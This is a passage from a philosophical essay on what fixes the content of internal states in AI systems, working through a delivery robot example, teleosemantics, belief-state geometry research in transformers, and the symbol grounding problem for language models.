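The covered route succeeds exactly when it is raining, so W means that it is raining. Success semantics therefore rules out the wet-pavement reading, even though W would be right more often if it meant that the pavement is wet. It also lets us say, as we wanted to earlier, that the 45 detours after the cleaner's visits were mistakes.

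Now suppose the robot wants dry parcels and doesn't mind delay. The covered route then succeeds in any weather. An action based on W fulfils the robot's desire whatever the world is like, so W's truth condition is trivial and W can't be false. When W is off, the robot takes the direct route, which succeeds only if it isn't raining. With this goal, then, W's being on and W's being off no longer have opposite contents, as we had been assuming they did.

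The same account applies to the robot that slows its wheels. If its goal is to avoid skidding without wasting time, slowing down succeeds when the pavement is slippery, so W means something like "the pavement is slippery." With the same record, W can therefore mean that it is raining, that the pavement is slippery, or nothing in particular, depending on the goal it serves.

So it matters where the goals get their content. A desire's content is usually defined as what the desire would bring about if the agent's beliefs were true, but this is circular if beliefs get their content from desires. Whyte's solution was to start with basic desires, such as a desire to eat cherries. Roughly, such a desire is for whatever makes it go away and also makes the agent more likely to repeat what worked. A punch in the stomach might also end a desire for cherries, but it wouldn't make the agent more likely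 to seek another punch. Someone who wants real cherries but is equally satisfied by imitation ones is a harder case. Here Whyte appealed to what would still satisfy her if her senses were better.

A robot that never learns has no basic desires in this sense. If we say that it wants dry parcels because the engineers programmed it to keep them dry, the content of its goal comes from the engineers' intentions, and the content of W comes from that goal. A robot that learned from rewards would be a better candidate for having basic desires.

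### Burst pipes and locked cupboards

Even when an agent's goal is fixed, its actions rarely depend on one belief. The philosopher Simon Blackburn objected that a true belief can't guarantee success, because any number of the agent's other beliefs may be false. The standard reply, as Nanay reports it, treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. My belief that the cookies are in the cupboard combines with different beliefs to produce different actions, and its content is whatever contributes to the success of all those actions when the other beliefs are true.

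If a state guides only one kind of action, more than one meaning can fit its successes and failures. I said that the first robot's W means rain because the detour succeeds only in rain. But W could also mean that the pavement is wet, if the robot has a built-in assumption that a wet pavement means rain. The detours after the cleaner's visits would then fail because the assumption was false, although W was true. If W also controls the wheels, the second reading looks better. After the cleaner has passed, slowing down succeeds and the detour fails, which makes sense if W correctly registers the wet pavement and only the choice of route relies on the assumption. So a state with many uses gives the role theorist much more evidence about its meaning than a state with one.

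Some failures don't come from false beliefs. If the cupboard is locked and I have never thought about locks, I won't get the cookies even though everything I believe about them is true. Whyte replied that we act only if we also believe that nothing will get in the way. Nanay thinks this reply fails however we understand the extra belief. If it is whatever belief we need to act, it needn't guarantee success, because people often try things they think may not work. If we define it as the belief whose truth would guarantee success, the theory holds by definition and explains nothing. The robot has no state for "nothing will get in the way", and we would be inventing one just to make the theory work.

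Lucky successes raise a related problem. Suppose a pipe has burst above the direct route on a dry day, and a false alarm sends the robot under cover. The parcels stay dry, and the delay was necessary. A defender of success semantics will say that one lucky success doesn't make W true, because a belief's truth condition is what guarantees success in general. But the successes don't all depend on rain. The covered route is worth taking whenever anything on the direct route, such as rain or a burst pipe, would soak the parcels. If we follow Whyte's principle strictly, W means that the direct route would soak the parcels, not that it is raining. We could say that rain normally explains the robot's success, but then we need an account of "normally", as the correlation theory did.

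Nanay concludes that success semantics should return to something like Ramsey's more modest proposal. Ramsey didn't apply it to beliefs that people consciously express in words, and Nanay restricts it to the simple states that directly guide action. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that revised versions like Nanay's leave the theory's problems unsolved. Even if a modest version works for a state like W, it would not by itself explain what a language model's state for "Proust was a French author" means.

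### The best interpretation

We took the robot's goal as given and worked out W's content, whereas interpretationists try to work out beliefs and goals together. Chalmers quotes David Lewis's statement of the problem, in which we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's interpreter has only the facts about Karl's behaviour. For Davidson and Daniel Dennett, Karl's having certain beliefs and desires consists in his behaviour making sense as that of a rational agent who has them.

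An interpreter who watches the first robot might suppose that it wants dry parcels without needless delay, and that W means rain. She could also suppose that it wants to keep its wheels dry, and that W means the pavement is wet. Both hypotheses explain why it goes under cover when W is on. The wheel hypothesis makes the robot right on more days, so charity about truth doesn't favor the parcel hypothesis. A better test is to watch the robot when it has no parcels. If it then takes the direct route even when the pavement is wet, it probably doesn't care about keeping its wheels dry.

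More observation won't rule out every alternative interpretation. Wilder, who studies how language models make decisions, points out that we can make any behaviour look rational if we attribute strange enough beliefs and preferences. For example, the robot might want to soak the parcels and be wrong about where the rain falls. To exclude this interpretation, an interpreter needs some standard for what a system in the robot's position ought to believe and want. Interpretationists accept this, and Dennett builds such a standard into his theory. But then the content of W depends partly on a standard of rationality, and not only on what W does. If two interpretations meet that standard equally well, an interpretationist should probably say that there is no fact about which is right.

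Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude in *AI Wellbeing* that all viable forms of interpretationism imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Language agents are programs built around a language model that store observations and plans as English sentences and consult them when deciding what to do. The paper's main example is a group of agents living in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. It is hard to explain how these conversations were related without mentioning the party.

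This claim is about what the theories imply, so it is only as convincing as they are. A common worry is that people attribute minds too readily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic animation in which viewers saw moving triangles and circles as chasing and fighting one another. It also describes the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users credited it with understanding on very little evidence. But interpretationists require more than people's willingness to attribute beliefs. On Dennett's version, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, the attribution has to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. This requirement is meant to exclude thermometers. It probably excludes our robot as well, since "the sensor switches W on, and W selects the covered route" already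 predicts everything it does. The party planner is a much better candidate for having beliefs.

### Too many links

On all of these theories, what one state means tends to depend on many others. Jerry Fodor and Ernest LePore thought this was fatal to conceptual role semantics. If every inference counts towards meaning, two people who disagree about whether snakes are dangerous mean slightly different things by "snake", and by everything they connect with snakes. It is then hard to see how they could disagree about the same claim, or how either could come to reject a claim she once believed. Likewise, further training that altered some of a language model's inferences could change the content of all its states, including those whose content we thought we had identified.

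The obvious reply is that only some links matter. Block mentions several candidates, such as inferences that people find immediately compelling, or the basic regularities that explain the rest of a word's use. A more traditional candidate is the links that hold by meaning alone, like the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried", but W. V. Quine doubted that we can separate these from ordinary facts. Block also suggests that similar meanings, rather than identical ones, may be enough for comparing people with one another and for explaining how someone changes her mind. This seems right for most practical purposes. An engineer who compares a model before and after an update usually wants to know whether a state still plays roughly the same role.

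Similarity of role doesn't help explain mistakes, however, because actual roles include them. In an example Block takes from Saul Kripke, someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. She may mean addition and have made an error, or she may mean a function that gives 5 for these two numbers and matches addition everywhere else. She could be disposed to say the same things in both cases. Checking whether she would correct herself may not settle the question, because people can also make mistakes when they correct themselves. This is a version of the problem that the correlation theory had with foxes and dogs, and role theorists have not clearly solved it either.

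### One pattern, many things

Even if we could list all of a system's internal links and knew which of them mattered, the list would still fit too many interpretations of the system's states. Versions of this argument go back to the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. An example with three items is enough to show how it works.

Imagine the robot has a map with three states, A, B and C, and arrows from A to B, B to C and A to C. The engineers think of A as the depot, B as the bridge and C as the market, with the arrow meaning "is north of". The depot is in fact north of the bridge, and the bridge is north of the market, so the map is accurate.

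Now let A stand for the bridge, B for the market and C for the depot, and let the arrow stand for an invented relation, "norther than". The bridge is norther than the market and the depot, the market is norther than the depot, and the relation holds in no other case.

| Claim | Engineers' reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| A → B | The depot is north of the bridge (true) | The bridge is norther than the market (true) |
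| B → C | The bridge is north of the market (true) | The market is norther than the depot (true) |
| A → C | The depot is north of the market (true) | The bridge is norther than the depot (true) |
| C → A | The market is north of the depot (false) | The depot is norther than the bridge (false) |

Every claim keeps its truth value, although each state now stands for a different place. The states could even stand for a teapot, the Moon and the number 7, because in mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, and we can always choose the pairs we need. So if only the pattern of links fixes the map's content, we learn almost nothing from the map except that at least three things exist.

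Requiring the arrow to stand for a natural relation would rule out "norther than", which looks like cheating, but it wouldn't be enough to fix the arrow's meaning here. If A is the market, B the bridge and C the depot, the map is accurate with the arrow meaning "is south of", which is as natural a relation as "is north of". A richer map, with distances and landmarks, would exclude many more readings. One fixed point would also decide between north and south, since the arrow can't mean "is south of" once we know that A is the depot. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a few examples connecting words to things were enough to align a language model's internal structure with the real one. This suggests that a rich structure needs few fixed points, but it still needs some.

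The logical words, which seemed the best case for conceptual role semantics, have the same problem. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an electronic AND-gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). The 1s and 0s could stand for high and low voltage, or bright and dim, as well as true and false. If we take 1 to mean false and 0 to mean true, the same gate computes "or". They argue that a language model's "and" means conjunction only if the things it connects already have contents that can be true or false.

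Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and outputs. This is a good argument that the internal pattern doesn't fix content on its own. It doesn't show that the model's outputs have no meaning, since the two models would still differ in where their training text came from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this difference as a source of meaning because they think a speaker's intentions are also necessary, which is a separate and more disputable premise.

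### Roles that reach into the world

Putnam makes a similar point about natural kinds with his Twin Earth example. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that its rivers and taps contain a different chemical, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. When people on Earth think that water is greenish, they are thinking about H₂O, while their counterparts are thinking about XYZ. The two groups' thoughts play the same internal role but seem to have different contents. Likewise, if we installed a copy of our robot in a test hall with sprinklers instead of rain, the two robots would be internally the same.

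As Block describes it, Harman replies by letting roles extend beyond the body. Block calls these "long-arm" roles, in contrast to "short-arm" ones that stop at the senses and muscles. The long-arm role of the thought about water includes the lakes and glasses that cause it and that the thinker drinks from, and these contain H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Long-arm roles also answer the permutation argument. If state A steers the robot to the depot, and the sight of the depot switches A on, it is very strained to say that A stands for the bridge. Someone could also reinterpret the words "steers" and "switches on", but the robot would still arrive at the depot, because redescribing the causal connection that fixes the content doesn't change it.

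A long-arm role includes the correlations discussed in the previous section, so it has the same problems. W responds to wet pavement, whether or not the water comes from rain, but the detour it leads to is useful only in rain. A long-arm theorist can count both facts as part of W's role, but still has to explain which of them determines what W means when they conflict.

Block instead divides meaning into an internal factor, consisting of the short-arm role, and an external factor, consisting of reference and truth conditions. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor, because Superman is Clark Kent, but their internal factors differ, so someone can believe one and doubt the other. "Water is greenish" has the same internal factor on Earth and Twin Earth but a different external factor on each.

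Fodor and LePore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the internal role of "water is greenish" and be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions has to answer this, whether or not they treat the two as factors of meaning. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the question. A two-factor theory also gives the role theorist less than it may seem to. On this view, the internal factor can explain how the robot reasons with W, but whether W is true depends on the external factor, which needs another theory, perhaps a causal one, as Block suggests.

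### Tracking and inference

The philosopher Huw Price's distinction between two notions of representation helps explain why the two sides keep talking past each other. Leighton applies it to language models in *Do LLMs Speak?*. An e-representation (for "environmental" or "externalist") tracks something in its surroundings, as a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in a tank without making any inferences. An i-representation (for "inferential" or "internalist") has its status because of its place in a network of reasoning, including what it follows from and what it excludes. A theorem about prime numbers is an example, and it doesn't have to covary with anything in the environment.

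Leighton argues that language models' outputs clearly work well as i-representations. "The cat is on the mat" excludes "the cat is outside", and a model can usually respect such relations and respond to challenges. Theories disagree about what further connection with the world its outputs need in order to be about cats in the environmental sense. A critic who says that a model has never encountered a cat and a defender who says that it reasons well about cats may therefore both be right.

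Price's distinction doesn't resolve every disagreement, though. Someone who relies on a model's statement about a cat wants it to be true of the actual cat, not just to fit with the model's other statements. Leighton thinks social practice can connect the statement to the cat, because people check such statements against the world and withdraw them when they turn out wrong. Others insist on a causal link or a history of selection.

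On this distinction, the robot's state W tracks wet pavement better than it tracks rain, but it works as a claim about rain when the robot uses it as a premise for choosing a route. On a sunny morning after the cleaner has passed, W registers the pavement correctly and gives the robot a false premise about the weather. An engineer can use both descriptions to repair the robot, since she could either replace the sensor with one that detects falling rain or stop the robot from choosing its route by the state of the pavement.

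## Can training history tie correlation and role together?

The engineer has two possible repairs because W's cause and W's use suggest different contents. Teleosemantics, the main attempt to combine correlation and role, adds a fact about the past. Roughly, a state means whatever it had to correspond to for its use to succeed. If the robot has W because covered routes kept parcels dry in the rain, W means that it is raining. W still means this on the sunny morning after the cleaner has passed, so it is false then.

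Teleosemantic theories rely on a notion of function from biology. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even if the heart is damaged and can't pump. These theories treat misrepresentation similarly. A state can have the function of corresponding to rain and fail to perform it.

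### The frog and the pellet

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Near a pond this is usually an insect, but if an experimenter rolls a pellet past the frog, it snaps at that too. Has it made a mistake?

Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first teleosemantic theories in 1984, would say that it has. She looks at the "consumer" of a state, the system that uses it, which in the frog is the system for catching prey. Snapping fed ancestral frogs, and so helped this system spread, only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state's content is that there is frog food there. On Millikan's theory, the state doesn't have to be very reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn others, who dive for cover. Even if most slaps are false alarms, a slap can mean danger, provided there was danger often enough to make diving worthwhile.

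Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the state, and asks what natural selection favoured it for responding to. Nutritional value has no effect on a frog's eye, so no frog has ever had a disposition to respond to it, and selection can't favour a disposition that no animal has. Small, dark, moving things do affect the eye, so Neander takes the content to be something like *small, dark and moving*, which makes the frog right about the pellet. But frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and on Neander's view these frogs misrepresent what they see.

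The frog's visual system detected small dark things, and this helped frogs because those things were food. Both facts help explain why frogs have the system, so we can't settle whether it represents small dark things or food just by asking what it is for.

Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation lets some of them see red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill towards something red, and so they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means that there are fewer snorf this way, because climbing was useful for avoiding snorf. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state means red, as it would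 on Neander's theory. Millikan accepts the surprising result. She asks how else an animal could represent something as nutritious, since nobody can see nutritional value.

Her theory also risks making contents too specific. Snapping at a fly helped a frog only if the fly carried no fatal infection and no crow was standing nearby, and it seems wrong to include these conditions in what the frog sees. Neander's theory avoids this problem but covers much less. She offers it only for states of perception, and it would not explain thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow can't cause them.

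### What the robot's score rewarded

Now suppose that nobody designed W's link to the covered route. A training program adjusted the robot's settings after each trip to raise a score, with 10 points for dry parcels and a deduction of 2 points for the detour. We can use the record of 1,000 days to see how much the robot gained by following W instead of always taking the direct route:

| Kind of day | Detours | Change in score per detour | Total |
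|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, pavement wet | 180 | +8 | +1,440 |
| No rain, cleaner wets the pavement | 45 | −2 | −90 |
| No rain, pavement dry | 15 | −2 | −30 |
| All | 240 | | +1,320 |

The whole gain came from rainy days, and the detours after the cleaner's visits reduced it. On Millikan's theory, then, W means that it is raining.

Neander's theory also seems to give W the content that it is raining, even though the sensor responds to the pavement. She adds a condition for choosing between near and distant causes. If selection favoured responses to a nearer cause because they were a means of responding to a more distant one, the content is the more distant one. Rain switches W on by wetting the pavement, and responding to wet pavement raised the score because it was a way of responding to rain. The same condition rules out the shine and the sensor's voltage as the content.

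The frog is different because nutritional value doesn't cause its state. A robot with a camera pointed at the sky would be more like the frog. If dark clouds switched W on before any rain fell, the rain would not cause W. Millikan would still say that W means rain, but Neander would say that it means dark clouds.

Training history also helps with the burst pipe, which was a problem for success semantics. No pipe burst during training, so pipes don't explain why the robot learned to make detours. It is less clear whether W means that it is raining or that water is falling on the direct route, because the two always occurred together in training and either would explain the score.

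### Shea's account

Shea brings history, correlation and use together in a more systematic way. His account has three steps:

- Identify a task function. This is an outcome that the system produces robustly and that some process, such as natural selection or learning with feedback, has stabilised. For our robot it is delivering dry parcels without needless delay.
- Look for internal states with a relation to the world that the system could exploit. The relation may be a correlation, or it may be a structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things outside.
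- Ask which of these relations directly explains how the system performs its task. That relation fixes the content.

W's correlation with rain directly explains why the parcels stayed dry. Its correlation with wet pavement helps explain this only because wet pavement usually goes with rain. On this account, W therefore means that it is raining.

Structural correspondence is useful for maps. One of Shea's case studies is the cognitive map in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. The invented relation "norther than" fitted the arrows on our robot's map as well as "is north of" did. But if the robot uses the map to plan its trips, it reaches the market because the arrows match real directions, and the invented relation doesn't explain that success. This is a better answer to the permutation argument than insisting on natural relations, because it gives a reason for preferring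 one correspondence to another.

Shea's account is about simple representations, such as those that adjust our steps as we walk along a street. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases. W is probably simple enough for the account, but many of a language model's states may not be.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. It then repeats this with other examples. There is normally only one network, so it doesn't compete with others, and nothing reproduces.

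Teleosemantics may not need copying or selection among variants. Functions matter to the theory because a thing's past effects explain why it is there, and philosophers have long accepted that learning can provide such explanations. Justin Garson argued in 2011 that selection requires only that some variants last longer than others, without any copying. Gradient descent doesn't quite fit even this description, because it calculates an improvement instead of trying several variants and keeping the best. But if training strengthened the link between W and the covered route because doing so reduced the error, then the link's effects explain why it is there. That seems to be enough for the theory, although philosophers have not agreed on a general definition of the functions that count.

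Some patterns in a trained network may be by-products with no function, like the heart's thump, because they never reduced the error. A researcher who finds a state that correlates with truth would need further evidence that training favoured the state because of that correlation. One test would be to disable the state in copies of the network saved during training and see whether the error rises.

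Training also selects for what raises the actual score, rather than for what the engineers intended. Suppose they wanted to reward dry parcels but put the moisture sensor under the robot, where wet pavement splashes it. A detour after the cleaner's visit would then raise the score just as a detour in the rain does. Training would have favoured W for its correlation with wet pavement, and W would mean that the pavement is wet.

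The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, defends a less biological version of the theory, in which a thing means what it has been optimised to reflect. Gradient descent optimised a language model, people optimised the gradient-descent algorithm, and evolution optimised people, but Demski sees no need to make evolution part of the definition. His definition also explains why a map is about a town and the town isn't about the map. Each carries information about the other, but the mapmaker changed the map to fit the town.

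Lies are an awkward case for this definition. Someone who lies that the sun is green today hasn't chosen those words to match the sun, but the words still mean that the sun is green today. Demski replies that we should look at the whole society's efforts to keep words meaningful, which include norms against lying and misusing words. This is plausible, but it means several optimising processes with different aims can act on one sentence, and we need to know which of them fixes its meaning.

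### A source that nobody sees

The robot's score depended on the weather. A network that learns only to predict the next symbol in a sequence gets no such feedback, but it can still need a state that tracks something besides symbols, as a small example shows.

A hidden source is in state A or state B, each equally likely at first. At every step it emits a "1" or a "0" and then stays in the same state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1. It emits a "1" with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. Suppose the first symbol is a "1". An ideal predictor that knows these probabilities would work out the next one as follows:

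- The probability of a "1" at the start was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. Of this, 0.40 came from A, so the probability that the source was in A when it emitted the "1" is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73.
- The source may since have switched, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1, or about 0.68.
- The probability that the next symbol is a "1" is therefore 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

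The predictor then repeats the calculation with each new symbol, starting from its latest probability for A:

| Symbols so far | Probability that the source is in A now | Probability that the next symbol is "1" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The best prediction after a "1" depends on whether the symbol before it was a "1" or a "0", so remembering only the last symbol is not enough. The best predictor has to maintain a state that rises and falls with the probability of A. Training that rewards good predictions will favour such a state, even though the program that computes the score has no access to the source.

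But the example doesn't show that the state is about the source. The 0.73 for where the source was, the 0.68 for where it is and the 0.64 for the next symbol all carry the same information, since we can calculate any one of them from any other. (The 0.64 is 0.3 plus half of 0.68.) If we ask, as Shea does, which correlation most directly explains the network's success, it may well be the one with the next symbol, because the score depends on that symbol.

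### Belief-state geometry

Researchers who study such sources use "belief state" for the probabilities that the ideal predictor assigns to the hidden states, here 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. A predictor can have a belief state in this technical sense without having beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on symbols from hidden sources. One source had three states, so each belief state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. The ideal predictor's belief states form a fractal pattern in this triangle. The researchers fitted a fixed linear rule to turn the network's 64 activations into the three probabilities, and recovered almost the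 same pattern. It emerged gradually during training, and it collapsed to a single spot when they shuffled the belief states so that they no longer matched the inputs.

For that source, as for ours, the next-symbol probabilities and the belief state carry the same information. A second source was more revealing because different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol. It emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. The second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but predicting the third requires remembering the first. The researchers found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the R² was only 0.31. So the network represented more than the next symbol. The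 match appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers, and they didn't test whether the network used the pattern to make its predictions.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a later paper on how transformers compute these patterns, notes that researchers have also found them in recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory.

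Even a perfect match would not determine the content, because, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden sources can produce exactly the same output statistics. Suppose our state A is really two states, each emitting a "1" with probability 0.8, and the source picks one at random whenever it would have been in A. No one could detect the difference from any sequence of symbols, or tell from the symbols whether A and B are kinds of weather or settings of a faulty machine.

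In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that no source with finitely many ordinary hidden states could generate, but which have a compact description in the mathematics of a single quantum bit. The networks' activations matched that description. Riechers and colleagues note that each point in the pattern of activations corresponds to a set of probabilities for all possible futures. A cautious reading is therefore that the networks group past sequences by what those sequences imply about later symbols, and it would be odd to conclude that the networks had beliefs about a quantum bit.

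A teleosemanticist can add that the actual source of the training symbols explains why the state was useful. If rain produced the symbols, the network's success depended on rain, even if a faulty machine could have produced the same ones. Training history can therefore distinguish rain from the faulty machine, which the symbols' statistics can't. But it doesn't settle whether the state represents the source or the future symbols, since both help explain the state's usefulness, much as food and small dark things both do in the frog's case.

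### States with no history of their own

Large language models can track sources that were not in their training data. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, including 30 designed for the study. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, the best linear readings of the belief state had R² values between 0.83 and 0.99.

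Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations. When they replaced the model's belief state with another, its predictions moved towards those that suited the new state, while inserting random belief states had no such effect. This is better evidence that the model uses its belief states than the earlier study provided. But a belief state includes information about the next symbol, and that part alone could have caused the change. It is still unclear whether the rest affects later predictions.

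Training can't have favoured a state for tracking a source that didn't yet exist, which is a problem for teleosemantics. Critics raise a similar problem about human desires. Probably nobody has ever wanted to dance round a magnolia tree under bright stars with two carrots for horns, so no past success can have given that desire its content. One reply is that we build new thoughts from familiar concepts. Another, which suits language models better, assigns the function to a general ability. In Dretske's later work, a visual system can have the function of indicating the angle of a line by taking on a different state for each angle. If pretraining favoured a general ability to work out the source of a sequence, a new state could get its content from that ability.

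The hidden source of ordinary prose is harder to identify. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write the training text for another. As the first model wrote, he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring so that the direction could change only to a neighbouring one. A linear probe of the second model's activations recovered the probabilities for the eight directions with an R² of 0.49. This is only weak evidence that the model learned the ring, because a control model, trained on text written with free jumps among the same eight directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The second model tracked a fact about the writer rather than about anything the text described, so the experiment leaves open whether training on text can also favour states about the world the text describes.

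### Swampman

Philosophers often test theories like these on an imaginary creature with no history. In Donald Davidson's 1987 story, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped his brain, so on a strictly historical theory his thoughts have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

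The AI counterpart would be a computer that generated random numbers and happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. The random model would give the same answers as the trained one, but according to a strictly historical theory, only the trained model's internal states would have content. An ordinary copy of the trained model differs from the random model because its weights result from the original's training.

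Some defenders of historical theories accept this. Demski reports David Papineau's reply that teleosemantics is a claim about what content actually is, like the claim that water is H₂O. On this view, imagining Swampman doesn't refute teleosemantics, just as imagining Twin Earth's XYZ doesn't show that water isn't H₂O. Shea agrees that Swampman would have no settled content at first but, as Landau and Keren explain, thinks he could acquire it by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback. A random language model whose weights never changed would have less opportunity to do this, unless adjusting to a conversation counts as learning.

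The alternative is to stop requiring a history. Demski distinguishes things that some process has optimised from things whose structure only looks optimised, meaning that we can predict a lot about them by assuming they serve a purpose. If looking optimised is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts have content. But drifting gas has probably formed the pattern "1+1=2" for an instant somewhere in the universe, and by the same standard that pattern seems to mean something too. Demski regards this as a choice between two useful notions, each with a drawback.

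A commenter on his post suggests a way to include Swampman and exclude the gas. Swampman has systems that produce internal states and other systems that use them, whereas nothing produced the pattern in the gas for anything else to use. This seems a reasonable way to separate things that have content from things that don't. It helps less in determining what the content is because, as the commenter admits, a state may have several possible users, and a historical theory can appeal to the one that past selection favoured.

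A swamp robot, a duplicate of our robot assembled by lightning, has the same problem. Its W would switch on and send it under cover as usual, but nothing in its past would make this a way of keeping its parcels dry rather than its wheels. If it then began making deliveries and learning from the score, rain would gradually come to explain why it kept taking the covered route.

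## Can a system trained on text represent the world beyond text?

The delivery robot has a sensor in the street, so rain can switch W on. A language model trained only on text has no such sensor. It learns from what people have written about rain, and it isn't obvious that any of its states could be about rain rather than about the word "rain".

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar question about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Someone who knew no language and tried to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese could look up one string of shapes after another, but would never learn what any of them stood for. The symbol grounding problem is to explain how symbols in a machine could have meaning in themselves, without a human to interpret them.

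Bender and Koller make the same point about language models with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is extremely good at noticing which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders with the sort of replies the other would have sent. The replies may be convincing, but the octopus has never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with the fruit.

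Both stories rely on an intuition. Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the octopus story is strongest if a state can be about the world only through causal or informational links to it. But even then the octopus is in a better position than it seems, because coconuts caused the islanders to write about coconuts, so the signals have some causal link with the fruit. It is unclear whether such an indirect link is enough for the octopus's states to be about coconuts.

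### Grounding through other people's words

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that it can be, if the system also has the right history. They call the modern version of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem because language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, instead of symbols. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding:

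- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, such as the word "Paris" to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement, such as "football" to the feel of kicking a ball.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do when they work out together what they mean.
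- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of medical rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. Harnad hoped to ground symbols in sensory images, but we would then have to explain what makes a sensory image of a dog about dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for logical words like "and", whose meaning may consist in their links to other words. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) argues that the problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind.

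The published version of the paper (2026) takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people wrote the training text and the world affected what they wrote. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because other people have told us about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) doubts other parts of their argument but agrees that a model's connection to the world is much like the one people often have with the things they talk about.

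Williams raises a difficulty for indirect links. People constantly use words when the things they name are absent. They discuss the past and the future, make false claims and tell stories, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. This is a good objection to the idea that a text-only model could have a state meaning "there is a coconut here", but it is less troubling for lasting facts. People who write "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" may be nowhere near Warsaw, but they write it because Warsaw is the capital, and most would have written something else if the capital were Kraków. We earlier required this kind of dependence for a reliable correlation. Lies and fiction weaken it, and there may be little of it on subjects where most of what people write is false.

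### Does fine-tuning supply the history?

The condition about selection is harder to meet. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and whether a prediction succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on fine-tuning. In their simplest example, judges choose the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they chose. Training preserves the states that help the model give true answers, because those states carry information about the facts. The model can still make up a fact, but when it does, its states fail to perform their function.

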